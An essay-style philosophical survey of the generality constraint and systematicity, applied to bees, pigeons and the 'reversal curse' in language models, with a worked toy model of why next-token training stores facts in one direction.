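Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that thought is systematic closely resembles the generality constraint. They argued that there are no punctate minds, which could understand "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". Clapp and Duhau explain that the two principles have different purposes. Evans set a condition that anything must meet to count as thought, whereas Fodor took it as an obvious empirical fact that minds are systematic and wanted to know why. Discovering a punctate mind would refute Fodor's generalisation, but Evans could respond by denying that the creature was thinking.

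Evans's constraint also covers more than Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition. On Clapp and Duhau's reading, the definition covers only rearrangements of the same words, so it does not require someone who understands "John loves the girl" to understand "Sam loves the girl". Evans's constraint extends to every suitable concept the thinker has. Fodor and Pylyshyn's examples also seem to require only that a person recognise the rearranged sentence as grammatical, which is far less than knowing what it would be for that sentence to be true.

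Clapp and Duhau argue that this undemanding definition becomes trivial when we apply it to thought. If each of a creature's thoughts were a single unit without parts, like an entry in a phrase book, there would be no rearrangements for the creature to fail to grasp, so it would count as systematic by default.

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks do not guarantee systematicity. A system that builds its representation of "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" from separate symbols can ordinarily also represent Bill introducing Ann to Claire. A neural network may represent the first situation without representing Ann, Bill and Claire separately, so it might not be able to represent the second. In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported a training method that they believed answered this challenge. Their network learned miniature languages in which some invented words stood for coloured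 discs and others for operations such as repeating a disc three times. Goodale and Mascarenhas retested the network and found that it struggled with rules only slightly different from those in its training, and behaved unsystematically on many familiar kinds of problem.

They also argue that perfect scores would not have answered Fodor and Pylyshyn, who never denied that a network could behave systematically but wanted an explanation of why minds do so without exception. In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) likewise distinguish systematic behaviour from the systematic representations that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind, and find that existing tests mostly measure behaviour. This distinction is close to the one between the closure claim and the explanatory claim, since a test of behaviour can show which combinations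 a system handles but not whether it handles them through one ability.

Such tests also vary in difficulty. Vegner and colleagues use a scale that Robert Hadley proposed in 1994. A learner is weakly systematic if it can handle new combinations of familiar words, as long as each word has already appeared in the same grammatical position. It might understand "Mary loves John" after learning from other sentences with Mary as the subject and John as the object. A strongly systematic learner can also handle a word in a position where it has never appeared before. Hadley thought strong systematicity came closest to what people do. Evans's constraint makes no exception for unfamiliar positions, so a thinker who had only heard of Mary as someone others love should still be able to think of her as loving someone.

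The generality constraint does not require thinkers to draw conclusions. Suppose someone believes that everyone on the early train is late today and that Omar is on it. They may never put the two together and conclude that Omar is late. The constraint requires only that they be able to entertain the thought that Omar is late. Fodor and Pylyshyn make a separate claim, that minds are coherent in their inferences as well as systematic in their thoughts. A symbolic system could infer "someone introduced Bill to Claire" from "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" by working on the form of the sentence. The constraint also does not require thinkers to be able to think infinitely many thoughts. Someone who could think only the nine thoughts in the grid would satisfy it.

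### Must every combination make sense?

Someone who can think that two is prime and that Caesar is bald has all the concepts needed to think that Caesar is prime. Evans did not want the constraint to require thoughts like this, so he added in a footnote that the predicate must be appropriate to the category of the subject. Peacocke similarly limits each predicate concept to a "range of significance", the things of which it can be true or false.

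In 2004, the philosopher Elisabeth Camp argued that there should be no such restrictions. People can often work out what follows from an absurd sentence. For example, if Caesar is a prime number, then a prime number crossed the Rubicon. Camp pointed out that listeners rely on such consequences to interpret metaphors, such as Macbeth's remark that life is a walking shadow. In her view, we have no good reason to deny that sentences with such consequences could be true or false, so competent thinkers can, and should be able to, grasp the thoughts these sentences express.

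A defender of restrictions can reply that people can draw conclusions from a sentence without understanding it, because they can apply the rules of logic to meaningless words. Clapp and Duhau give an example that also favors restrictions, although they direct it at Fodor. Most people know roughly what would make "Obama passed the health care bill" true. They can see that "the health care bill passed Obama" is grammatical, but out of context they have no idea what would make it true. Clapp and Duhau add that someone might use the sentence to say something true in suitable circumstances, and Camp could take this to show that the difficulty is the missing context.

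Grzankowski sides with Camp and sees no reason to forbid the thought that Churchill is prime unless one already holds a theory like Peacocke's. It is also difficult to decide which combinations to forbid. Fodor, for example, could not easily have used a category restriction to deal with the health care bill, because he would have had to separate nonsense from falsehood without the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, which he rejected. Testing whether someone meets the constraint does not require settling this dispute, because the test can use combinations that everyone accepts, such as one person being another's teacher.

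### An ideal or a strict condition?

Shortly after stating the constraint, Evans conceded that it might be an "ideal" to which people's actual thoughts conform only approximately. Richard Kimberly Heck's 2007 version is that someone who can think that a is F and that b is G will *typically* be able to think that a is G and that b is F. Some leeway is desirable because, as Grzankowski mentions, people may be unable to form a particular thought after a blow to the head, or because the thought would be too traumatic. A grieving man who can't bring himself to think that his wife is dead still has a concept of her.

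If the generality constraint allows enough exceptions, it no longer excludes anything. Clapp and Duhau argue that Evans left three matters open: what it takes to be able to have a thought, what it takes to entertain one, and which combinations, and how many, a thinker must manage. Ordinary people will probably fail the constraint if we set strict standards on all three, while lax standards on all three make it true but nearly uninformative. Anyone who relies on the constraint in an argument therefore has to specify which version they are using, and Clapp and Duhau show that several well-known arguments lack this specification.

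Grzankowski keeps the constraint informative by asking what happens when nothing interferes. The grieving man could have the thought if his grief eased. Heck described a limit on vision that remains even with perfect eyesight and full attention. When we look at a chart of many small colour patches, we can see that two adjoining patches match, but we may not be able to see whether a distant third patch matches them, even though we can see all three. This kind of difference led Evans to distinguish thought from perception. When a defender of the ideal version blames interference, we can ask for independent evidence of it, such as a return of the thought once the cause has gone.

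### Bees, pigeons and weaker versions

Some philosophers use the constraint as a test for whether animals think. *Invertebrate Minds*, an essay on ethics, describes the view that a creature has a mind only if its concepts can combine in every possible way. In his 2009 chapter *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)*, Peter Carruthers argues that this version of the constraint is too strict. Outside the hive, a honeybee navigates by the sun and can represent nectar as 200 metres north of the hive. Inside, it finds its way in the dark by gravity and smell, and can represent the brood chamber as above it. But it may be unable to connect the two systems to represent nectar as 200 metres north of the brood chamber.

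Carruthers defends a weaker constraint, under which a creature must be able to combine each of its concepts with some of its others, but need not be able to combine it with all of them. This version supports the claim that invertebrates, including bees, have concepts. In *Do honeybees have concepts?*, Aguilera Dreyse (2011) argues against Carruthers's earlier work, claiming that honeybees do not meet the generality constraint at all.

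Clapp and Duhau object, on different grounds, that the missing thought about the brood chamber would not break even the strong constraint. If a bee uses separate systems of representation inside and outside the hive, each with its own grammar, then the mixed combination is not well formed in either system, and being unable to think something ungrammatical doesn't violate the constraint. But this defence could excuse any failure, because whenever a creature can't combine two of its representations, one could say that they belong to different systems. To avoid this, we would need an independent way of telling where one system ends and another begins. Bees use different senses in the two settings, which is some evidence of a boundary.

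Imogen Dickie takes a middle position between "all" and "some" in *The Generality of Particular Thought* (2010). She argues against the strong constraint and for a version that requires only a "reasonable range" of combinations in each direction. This fits how we treat people, who can usually think many things about anyone they know but may be unable to think some odd combinations. Her version doesn't specify how wide a reasonable range has to be, so a creature in the bee's position could remain a borderline case.

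A further challenge comes from how animals and people judge quantities without counting. Weiskopf, in *The Architecture of Higher Thought* (2020), describes a system that quickly estimates how many things are in a group. It can tell two groups apart only if the ratio between their sizes is large enough, a pattern psychologists call Weber's law. The system is not tied to any one sense, so we can't dismiss it as mere perception, but it can do only a few simple computations.

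In *The Generality Constraint and the Structure of Thought*, Jacob Beck (2011) argues that the states of this system violate the constraint. A pigeon, for example, might be able to tell two numbers of pecks apart only if the larger is at least a quarter bigger than the smaller. It could represent 40 pecks as fewer than 50, and 38 as fewer than 48, so it would seem to have everything it needs to represent 48 as fewer than 50. But it couldn't do so, because the ratio is too close to one. This limit is part of how the system works, unlike a limit caused by an injury. Beck concludes that these states do not have conceptual content.

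One could reply that the pigeon never had separate concepts of 48 and 50. Its states may represent rough amounts, so that the same state serves for both numbers, and it may be able to recombine those states freely enough to satisfy the constraint. This is plausible, since pigeons probably have no concepts of exact numbers. Whether a creature satisfies the constraint therefore depends on first deciding which concepts it has. A pigeon that fails when we describe it as representing 48 and 50 may pass when we describe it as representing "about this many".

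### What a clear violation would look like

The philosopher Martin Davies imagined a creature that can detect a hawk diving on a beetle but cannot detect a beetle diving on a hawk. If that detector is all it has, the creature does not combine a concept of hawks with a concept of beetles, and we have no reason to credit it with either. On a strict reading, no thinker violates the constraint, because a creature that cannot recombine the parts of a thought did not have that thought in the first place. Philosophers who call something a violation mean that a creature seemed to have a thought but could not recombine its parts.

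To show that a creature violates the constraint, we would first need evidence that it had the other concepts in question and that the missing combination made sense. We would then need to show that it could not entertain the combination in any of the ways that thinkers normally can, which would mean finding that it failed across different tasks and wordings with nothing interfering. A single task could mislead us in either direction. Vegner and colleagues recall that some animals passed a test of whether they grasped "same" and "different" by responding to how much variety there was in a set of items, without comparing the items. A young child, on the other hand, may do badly on a test through distraction or lack of interest.

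Suppose a man says that Nadia is Omar's teacher. He can tell us many other things about both of them, and he understands what it is for Pia to be Nadia's teacher. But he can't understand the suggestion that Omar is Nadia's teacher. Even with the sentence in front of him and plenty of time, he can't imagine it being true, say what would follow from it, or recognise evidence for it. We would have to conclude that he did not fully understand his original remark. If he merely couldn't remember who Nadia's teacher was, but understood at once when we told him, he would have met the constraint.

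## Does failing to reverse a fact violate the constraint?

A man who cannot understand the suggestion that Omar is Nadia's teacher lacks a concept, whereas a man who has only forgotten who her teacher is does not. A language model that fails on a reverse question might resemble either of them. Anyone who infers from the reversal curse that models have no concepts is treating the model like the man who cannot understand. The argument has three premises and a conclusion, with A and B standing for whatever the training sentence connects:

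1. Anyone who has concepts can recombine them in the way the generality constraint requires.
2. Anyone who can recombine concepts in this way, and can think that A is B, can also think that B is A.
3. Language models that have learned "A is B" cannot think that B is A.
4. So these models lack the concepts needed to think that A is B, even when they produce the sentence correctly.

No one seems to have published the whole argument. Premise 1 comes from Evans, and the nearest source for premise 2 is Marcus's remark about a's relation to b and b's relation to a. But Marcus was following Fodor and Pylyshyn, not Evans, and he concluded that neural networks are less systematic than reasoning machines ought to be, which is not quite the claim that the networks have no concepts.

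Premise 3 rests on the experiments of Berglund and colleagues, who were writing about what models learn from a sentence, not what they can think. They also softened their description of the result. In the first version of their abstract, they called it "a basic failure of logical deduction". In a later version, they dropped the phrase and added that models can deduce the reversed fact when the original is in the prompt.

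The argument works only if premise 1 is read strictly. If a thinker only needs to manage a reasonable range of combinations, as Dickie proposes in *The Generality of Particular Thought*, then a model could miss the reversed thought about Daphne Barrington and still have a concept of her. In the *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, an online discussion of a book about concepts, the book's author allows that some important features of human conceptual thinking may not be necessary for having concepts. Reversing facts with ease could be one of them. But premise 2 is hard to derive even from the strictest version of the constraint.

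### Which sentences can be reversed?

Evans stated the constraint for thoughts in which a thing has a property. From "Daphne Barrington is a director", we can replace the person to get "Uriah Hawthorne is a director", or the property to get "Daphne Barrington is a composer", but neither replacement yields "a director is Daphne Barrington". In the forum discussion of *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"*, one participant objected that "the apple is red" does not imply "red is the apple". Premise 2 is wrong for plain predications like these because there is no reversed thought to have.

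We can restate a predication so that the property comes first. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes the curse as a failure to get from "A has a feature B" to "B is a feature of A". But "being a director is a feature of Daphne Barrington" adds nothing to "Daphne Barrington is a director", and understanding it requires the abstract concept of a feature, which someone could lack while knowing what a director is.

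A predication can also answer a reverse question, even though the sentence itself does not reverse. If someone asks for the name of a director, "Daphne Barrington" is one of many correct answers. A person who knows that she is a director but doesn't think of her when asked has had a lapse of memory.

The sentences in the main experiment are different because they contain the word "the". In a comment about Berglund and colleagues' work, posted on the linguistics blog Language Log, Dennis Paul Himes pointed out that "the" usually signals identity, as in "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies", while "a" signals membership of a group, as in "Socrates is a man". Identity is symmetric, so if a = b, then b = a. The experimenters intended each description to fit exactly one person, so the name and the description should be interchangeable.

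Another commenter suggested that a model might not have learned that a description such as "the ninth Chancellor of Germany" fits only one person. That would be a reason not to treat the sentence as an identity, but it would not excuse a wrong answer. Even if "A Journey Through Time" had two directors, Barrington would still be a correct answer when asked who directed it.

*Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) raises a broader doubt about treating ordinary sentences as equations. Its example is "A mental illness is the same as a physical illness". Someone who says this probably wants us to take mental illness as seriously as physical illness, and would not make the same point by swapping the two terms. If few sentences mean the same in both orders, there is little reason for a model to learn a general habit of reversing them. The paper concedes that it may be reasonable to expect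 reversal where the knowledge really is symmetric.

Berglund and colleagues claim the opposite about names and descriptions. People often vary the order of the two, sometimes within one document, so a text that contains "A is B" makes "B is A" more likely to appear elsewhere. A good learner should pick up this pattern and raise the probability of the reversed sentence. Either way, the dispute is about what a model could be expected to learn from its training text, and a model might learn badly and still be able to think whatever its concepts allow.

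Facts about families involve two people and a relation between them. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) complains that earlier descriptions of the curse were ambiguous and defines it for relations. On this definition, a model has the curse if it handles sentences of the form aRb well but has difficulty with

bR⁻¹a

where R⁻¹ is the converse of R. If R is "is a parent of", then R⁻¹ is "is a child of". The converse can be less obvious than this. From "X is the mother of Y" we can't conclude that Y is X's son, as another Language Log commenter noted, because Y may be a daughter. And to get back from "Y is X's child" to "X is Y's mother", we have to know that X is a woman.

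A thinker may also lack the converse concept. Berglund and colleagues suggest testing models on pairs such as "the cup is on the table" and "the table is under the cup". A small child who has learned "on" but not yet "under" could not form the second thought. This would not violate the generality constraint, which covers only the concepts a thinker already has. A missing concept can't explain language models' failures with "mother" and "son", since the models handle both words well in a prompt. Still, premise 2 is true of converse relations only if we add that the thinker has both concepts.

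### "Mary loves John" is a different test

Fodor and Pylyshyn's standard example of systematicity is that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". This swaps the people but keeps the relation, so it only resembles reversing a fact about a family, which changes the relation too.

| Original sentence | Changed sentence | If the original is true, the changed sentence |
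|---|---|---|
| Nadia is tired | Omar is tired | may be true or false |
| John loves Mary | Mary loves John | may be true or false |
| Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time" | The director of "A Journey Through Time" is Daphne Barrington | must be true |
| Mary Lee Pfeiffer is a parent of Tom Cruise | Tom Cruise is a child of Mary Lee Pfeiffer | must be true |

Evans's constraint and Fodor and Pylyshyn's systematicity both concern changes that can turn a truth into a falsehood. Someone who understands "John loves Mary" must be able to understand "Mary loves John", but they don't have to know whether it's true. We therefore can't test for this kind of understanding by asking for a fact. The reversal curse experiments ask for one because reversing "A is B" preserves its truth, and anyone who knows the original has all the information they need to answer. A wrong answer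 therefore suggests a failure of inference or recall.

Marcus's phrase about a's relation to b and b's relation to a fits both kinds of change, which may be why he took Fodor and Pylyshyn's passage to anticipate the new result so directly. For Goodale and Mascarenhas, a mind that could represent aRb but not bRa would differ in kind from a systematic one. The reversal curse does not show that models have this gap, because a model that cannot name Pfeiffer's son may still be able to process the sentence "Tom Cruise is the mother of Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and reject it.

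Success at reversal would not prove much about whether a model has concepts either. A family-tree program can answer every reverse question correctly by storing each parent with a list of children and following a rule for reading the list backwards, but nobody supposes that it thinks about parents or children.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim about inference is closer to the reversal curse. Goodale and Mascarenhas point out that a neural network may infer "someone introduced Bill to Claire" from "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" without being able to infer "Ann introduced someone to Claire". Both conclusions follow from the original, so this resembles the curse much more than the example of John and Mary does. A critic could reasonably cite the curse as evidence that models don't draw inferences systematically from the facts they learn in training. To conclude that models have no concepts, the critic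 would also have to show that having concepts requires drawing inferences systematically, and Evans's constraint doesn't require this.

### One thought or two?

Premise 3, that models cannot think the reversed thought, faces a dilemma. "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" and "The director of 'A Journey Through Time' is Daphne Barrington" express either the same thought or two different thoughts.

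There is a good case that "A is B" and "B is A" express the same thought. They use the same concepts and are true in exactly the same circumstances, and it is hard to imagine anyone who understood both accepting one and doubting the other. On this view, a model that can think that A is B can also think that B is A, but it has trouble retrieving the thought when prompted with B, or putting it into words in that order.

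A defender of the argument could reply that the model never had the thought in either order, because a thinker who really had it could reach it from the description as well as from the name. But this adds a new condition on having a thought. The generality constraint concerns which thoughts someone can have, and doesn't specify what must bring a thought to mind.

The case for counting "A is B" and "B is A" as two thoughts is stronger when they use converse relations, such as "parent" and "child". These are different concepts, a learner might acquire one before the other, and it can take a moment to see that one sentence follows from the other. If so, the reversed sentence expresses a second thought, but the constraint requires only that the model can entertain that thought, not that it believe or recall it. When the original fact is in the prompt, models usually give the reversed fact correctly,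 which suggests that they can entertain it.

Someone can entertain a thought about a fact she can't recall. Suppose a quiz contestant is asked who designed the Sydney Opera House. She once read that Jørn Utzon did, but she can't remember his name. She can still wonder whether the architect was a Dane, and she can consider Christopher Wren and reject him because he died in 1723. If someone whispers "Utzon", she immediately understands the suggestion that he designed it. She has the relevant concepts, even though she would score zero on a test that counted only correct names.

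A participant in the forum discussion described a similar case with ChatGPT. He asked what work won the physicist Ed Witten a Fields Medal, a mathematics prize, in 1990, and ChatGPT replied that Witten had never won one. When he asked who won the medal in 1990, ChatGPT included Witten in its list. This is only one anecdote, but if ChatGPT has thoughts at all, its denial was a thought that combined Witten with the medal. It could therefore combine the two and had failed only to retrieve the fact.

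Berglund and colleagues write that nobody can test directly whether a model has deduced "B is A", because models learn to predict what people would write rather than what is true. A model might have made the inference without showing it in its answers. The word "cannot" in premise 3 is also ambiguous. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin complain that researchers measure what models can do without having asked what it means for a model to be able to do something. A model that answers correctly under one prompt and incorrectly under another has the ability in one sense and lacks it in another. Evans's constraint needs the first sense, because a person can lapse once and still have the concept.

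### Can a defender rescue the argument?

A defender might reply that a model that reverses a fact given in its prompt is only copying, which it could do without knowing what it would be for the sentence to be true. Marcus describes this success as "matching a template" and is troubled that a model seems to grasp an abstraction in one setting but can't apply it in another.

An experiment with fathers and sons makes simple copying harder. In *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025), the prompt contains a sentence such as "The son of Michael is John" and then the unfinished sentence "The father of John is". A model that copies whatever followed "is" in the original sentence will answer "John", which is wrong. The experiment measures how strongly a model prefers the right name:

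Δ = log p(correct name) − log p(wrong name)

A value above zero means the model prefers the correct name, and a value below zero means it made a reversal error. Small GPT-2-type models showed a reversal curse here even though the fact was in the prompt. But they improved steadily when the unfinished sentence kept the original order, so that copying gave the right answer. An experimental design that works with representations of whole sentences reduced the error. According to the paper, Mistral, which had far more training, appears to have overcome it.

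So the defender is right about some models. Small models may be unable to reverse a fact given in the prompt, and an easy test can hide this. It is harder to explain what larger models do as copying. They could still solve the father-and-son problem by giving whichever of the two names is not in the question. That strategy would not have worked in Lampinen and colleagues' test with "more dangerous" and "less dangerous", because both answer options contained the same two nouns. Gemini 1.5 Flash did better on that test too when the facts were in its prompt.

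The burden of proof is also on the defender, who needs premise 3, which says that models cannot think the reversed thought. If models' success with facts in the prompt turned out to be only copying, we would lose a reason to believe that they can think the reversed thought, but this would not be evidence that they can't.

The flat likelihood seems to offer such a reason. Fine-tuned GPT-3 gave the correct name no detectably higher probability than a random one. The defender may say that this failure is too complete to be a slip, because an ability that misfires should still leave some trace. Someone with a name on the tip of their tongue, for example, can often tell that one suggestion is closer than another.

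The defender is right that this was probably not a slip. Training on name-first sentences seems to have created no usable link from the description to the name. But someone who has never heard of "A Journey Through Time" would also have flat likelihoods if we asked them who directed it, because they have no more reason to say "Daphne Barrington" than any other name. They can still entertain the thought that she directed it, because they know what directing is and can understand the suggestion when we make it. We should expect a flat likelihood from anyone who doesn't know the answer, whether or not they have the concepts. The model's flat likelihood shows that it learned less from the sentence than a person would, but it doesn't settle what the model can think.

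A better reply concerns the explanatory claim that a single ability to think of Barrington underlies all the thoughts about her. The dilemma does not affect this claim. Even if no thought is missing, or the model can entertain the missing one when someone supplies it, the defender can still say that the constraint holds for people because they have one lasting way of thinking about each individual, and that the model lacks this. When the sentence about Barrington is in the prompt, the model may form a way of handling her name that lasts only as long as the prompt. When the sentence is in its weights, the model may have only a disposition to follow her name with a description, which on this view has nothing except the name in common with what the model forms from the prompt.

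The defender can use a standard from Fodor and Pylyshyn. According to Vegner and colleagues, they held that in a systematic language a word makes approximately the same contribution to the meaning of every sentence it appears in, except in idioms. Someone who says "curiosity killed the cat" need not be thinking of a cat. "Daphne Barrington" could likewise be part of a fixed expression that the model has learned whole. The fine-tuned models did answer forward questions in wordings that were not in their training data, which a fixed expression would not allow. But all those answers used the same link from name to description, so they don't show that the name makes approximately the same contribution in every sentence.

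This reply makes a real point about concepts, but the reversal curse gives it little support. A single ability to think of someone doesn't guarantee that every description of her will call it up. A man may have heard from his colleague Ruth that she chairs the local allotment society, and still fail to think of Ruth when a neighbour asks who chairs it. He has one concept of Ruth, which he uses all day, but her role at the society doesn't reliably bring her to mind.

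A system can also have reusable parts that it can't arrange freely, like the grammar that allowed Ann only in the first position. Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues recount a similar example from the philosopher Aizawa in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In it, a machine's program lets it assemble "John loves Mary" from separate words but forbids "Mary loves John".

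The machine breaks Evans's constraint, so he would not credit it with concepts. But it still has a separate symbol for Mary, despite the missing sentence. Similarly, a model that fails to produce Barrington's name after a description might have a reusable representation of her that its training never connected to that description. A model might also reverse facts without having a single shared representation. Coda-Forno and colleagues found little sign of one even in models that do reverse facts. Whether a model reverses facts is therefore poor evidence for or against the explanatory claim, and testing that claim requires looking at other behaviour or inside the model.

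### What would show a real violation?

Berglund and colleagues tested models that had learned about Daphne Barrington only from sentences that put her name first. They used ten wordings that did not appear in training. One asks who the director is, another begins "Hailed as" and continues with the description, and a third says that the director wrote the article and breaks off where her name should come. In all ten, the model has to supply her name after her description. To show that the model violates the generality constraint, researchers would have to vary the task as well as the wording.

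| Test | Example | What failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (the test actually run) | Who is the director of "A Journey Through Time"? | The description does not bring her name to mind |
| New properties | Daphne Barrington has lost her voice. Which production has a director who can't shout instructions today? | The model can't combine what it learned about her with anything new |
| New subjects | Uriah Hawthorne is taking over Daphne Barrington's job as director. What will he be directing? | The model can't think of anyone else as having her role |
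| Recognition | Is the director of "A Journey Through Time" Daphne Barrington? | The model can't identify the thought as true even when someone presents it |
| Denial | Suppose the director of "A Journey Through Time" is not Daphne Barrington. What must be wrong in the articles about her? | The model has no grasp of what would make the thought false |
| Questions | How could a journalist check whether the director of "A Journey Through Time" is Daphne Barrington? | The model has no idea what would count as evidence for it |

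Only the recall test requires the model to produce Barrington's name. The other tests include it, so the model can answer them by forward recall. This would be a problem in an experiment on the reversal curse, because it would hide the model's failure to get from the description to the name, but it isn't one here, because the constraint doesn't require a thinker to reach a thought from any particular starting point. A model that can recall what Barrington directs and use that to work out what follows if she loses her voice has combined a thought about her with a new property.

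The tests would need two sets of controls. A fluent model can say sensible things about almost any name, so it might answer the question about the journalist just as well if the name belonged to nobody in its training data. Success would then show a general skill with names rather than a concept of Barrington. The questions about her voice and her successor avoid this problem, because only a model that has learned what she directs can answer them. Researchers should also ask parallel questions about someone the model knows from many sources, such as Valentina Tereshkova. If the model fails on these too, the questions may be too difficult, or fine-tuning on a few thousand short sentences may have damaged its ability to answer anything else.

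Some existing evidence on recognition favours the models. Lin and colleagues gave models a description and four names to choose from, and those that had learned the facts with the name first did far better than chance. A participant in the forum discussion reported a similar result when he asked GPT-3.5 to pick Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son from a list of actors. He took this as evidence that the problem is with retrieval, not logic, though he had spent about ten minutes adjusting the prompt.

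A critic could point instead to the model in the same study that had learned who composed "Abyssal Melodies" but credited Xavier Pendleton when it had to choose from a list. This is a worse failure than a missing name, because the model contradicted a fact it had learned. But in making this mistake, the model joined a different person to the property of having composed "Abyssal Melodies", which is the kind of step from "a is F" to "b is F" that Evans's constraint demands. This does not prove that the model had the thought, since it could write the sentence without grasping it. It does show that errors about who did what are not evidence that a thinker can't combine the people with the deeds.

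No published experiment seems to have run the whole series of tests on a model fine-tuned on facts in a single order. If such a model failed only the recall test, it would be like the quiz contestant who can't come up with Utzon's name. If it could recite Barrington's job when given her name but failed all the other tests about her, while passing the same tests about Tereshkova, it would be much more like the man who says that Nadia is Omar's teacher but can't make sense of Omar being Nadia's teacher.

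## Why does training store a fact in one direction?

A model that has learned about Daphne Barrington only from sentences that begin with her name has never had to predict her name from her description. We still need to explain why learning to predict the description from the name doesn't also teach the model to do the reverse.

### What training rewards

An autoregressive model gives a whole sentence a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each in the light of the tokens before it. If A and B are single tokens, this gives

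P(A is B) = P(A) × P(is | A) × P(B | A is)

A left-to-right language model computes the probability of the sentence "A is B" by multiplying the probability of A, the probability of "is" after A, and the probability of B after "A is". Training on the sentence raises these three probabilities. The probability of A given B is not among them, so training on the sentence does not raise it directly.

This left-to-right breakdown is the autoregressive factorisation of the probability, and it is one of several that probability theory allows. We could also start from the last word and work backwards:

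P(A is B) = P(B) × P(is | B) × P(A | is B)

A sentence of three tokens has six such orders, and a sentence of ten has more than three million. If the probabilities are consistent, every order gives the same product. Someone with consistent probabilities could therefore work out the reverse direction from the forward one by Bayes's theorem:

P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B)

Suppose 30 names are equally common and each always appears with its own description. For a name A and its description B, P(A) and P(B) are both 1/30 and P(B | A) is 1, so P(A | B) is also 1.

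A language model does not do this calculation, and nothing forces its outputs for different texts to be consistent. *The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a sequence of two tokens. A model can give a high value to P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₁) and a low value to P(x₁ | x₂) × P(x₂), even though the two products should be equal.

There is good evidence that what a model is trained to predict matters. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* fine-tuned one model, GLM-2B, on the invented celebrities in two ways. The model scored 0% in the reverse direction after learning to predict the next token, and 88% after learning to fill in blanks using the words on both sides. However, concluding from the training objective alone that a model has no reverse link would be the redescription fallacy. We need to examine how training changes the weights.

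### A network with four names

Imagine two married couples, Ann and Ben, and Cara and Dan. The training sentences are "Ann's husband is Ben" and "Cara's husband is Dan". Our network is a table of scores, with a row for each name that can appear in a question and a column for each name that can be the answer. A high score in Ann's row and Ben's column makes Ben a probable answer to a question about Ann. To get probabilities from the scores W, the network raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total for the row:

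P(answer y | question about x) = e^W(x, y) / (sum of e^W(x, z) over all names z)

All the scores start at zero, so each of the four names has a probability of 25%. When the network trains on a fact about x, gradient descent changes each score in x's row as follows:

change in W(x, y) = step size × (target − current probability of y)

The target is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the other names. With a step size of 1, Ben's score in Ann's row rises by 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the other three scores in that row fall by 0.25. After one step on each fact, the table looks like this.

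| Name in the question | Ann | Cara | Ben | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Cara | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probability that the model answers "Ben" to a question about Ann is now 48%. A second step raises it to 65%, and it approaches 100% with more training. Both facts are now stored in the forward block, the four scores at the top right where the wives' rows meet the husbands' columns.

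The reverse block is at the bottom left, where the husbands' rows meet the wives' columns. It is still at zero because each step changes only the row of the name in the question, and Ben and Dan have appeared only as answers. If we ask who Ben's wife is, each of the four names has a probability of 25%, and further training on the same two sentences will never change that.

Showing the network that marriages go both ways does not help. Suppose we add a third couple, Ella and Finn, and train on "Ella's husband is Finn" and "Finn's wife is Ella". This fills in Ella's and Finn's rows but leaves Ben's at zero. A person might notice the pattern and apply it to Ben, but the table cannot record the pattern because each score is for one pair of names in one order.

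### From the table to a transformer

Modern language models are transformers, many-layered networks in which a mechanism called attention determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* that a simplified transformer with one layer behaves much like our table. They trained it on sentences of the forms "A → B" and "B ← A", where the arrows stand for a relation and its converse, with some pairs appearing in both orders and others in only one. As training continues, the probability of the right answer approaches 1 in the trained direction. In the missing direction it never exceeds that of a blind guess, 1/M, where M is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

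The proof relies on strong simplifications: each name is a single token, each sentence has exactly three tokens, and the relevant weights start at zero. Zhu and colleagues also analysed a simpler network in which the vectors for different names can overlap slightly, so that training on one name has a small effect on others. They showed that this network still does poorly in the reverse direction if the vectors have enough dimensions.

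To test the result on a more realistic model, Zhu and colleagues trained a 24-layer GPT-2-style transformer on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in only one. It learned the training sentences almost perfectly. On the missing order of the 60 pairs, it did no better than random guessing, even though it had seen 140 examples of how the two orders are related. The scores it gave to one name following another were close to zero for the missing order, as the theory predicts.

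In a real transformer layer, unlike in this simplified model, the scores come from multiplying two matrices, so changing one matrix can alter many scores at once. Ben's row might therefore change even though he never appears in a question. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) handled this case in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* by analyzing where training ends up instead of following it step by step.

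Many different tables of scores fit the forward facts, including some that also give the right reverse answers. But gradient descent favours certain solutions over others. In this setting it tends towards the smallest table that keeps every right answer ahead of every wrong one by a fixed margin, with size measured by the nuclear norm, which adds up a matrix's singular values (roughly, how strongly it stretches vectors in each direction). Anything useful in the reverse block would make the table larger without improving any forward answer. Ma and colleagues therefore proved that, after training on forward facts alone,

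score of the right name − score of any other name from the same group = 0

In our example, the "same group" is the two wives. The network also gives scores to the relation words, with "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband". Training makes Ben and Dan more probable after "husband" and Ann and Cara less probable, so "wife" has the opposite effect. When asked for Ben's wife, the network gives Ann and Cara equal probabilities, both higher than the men's, so its output doesn't identify which of them is his wife.

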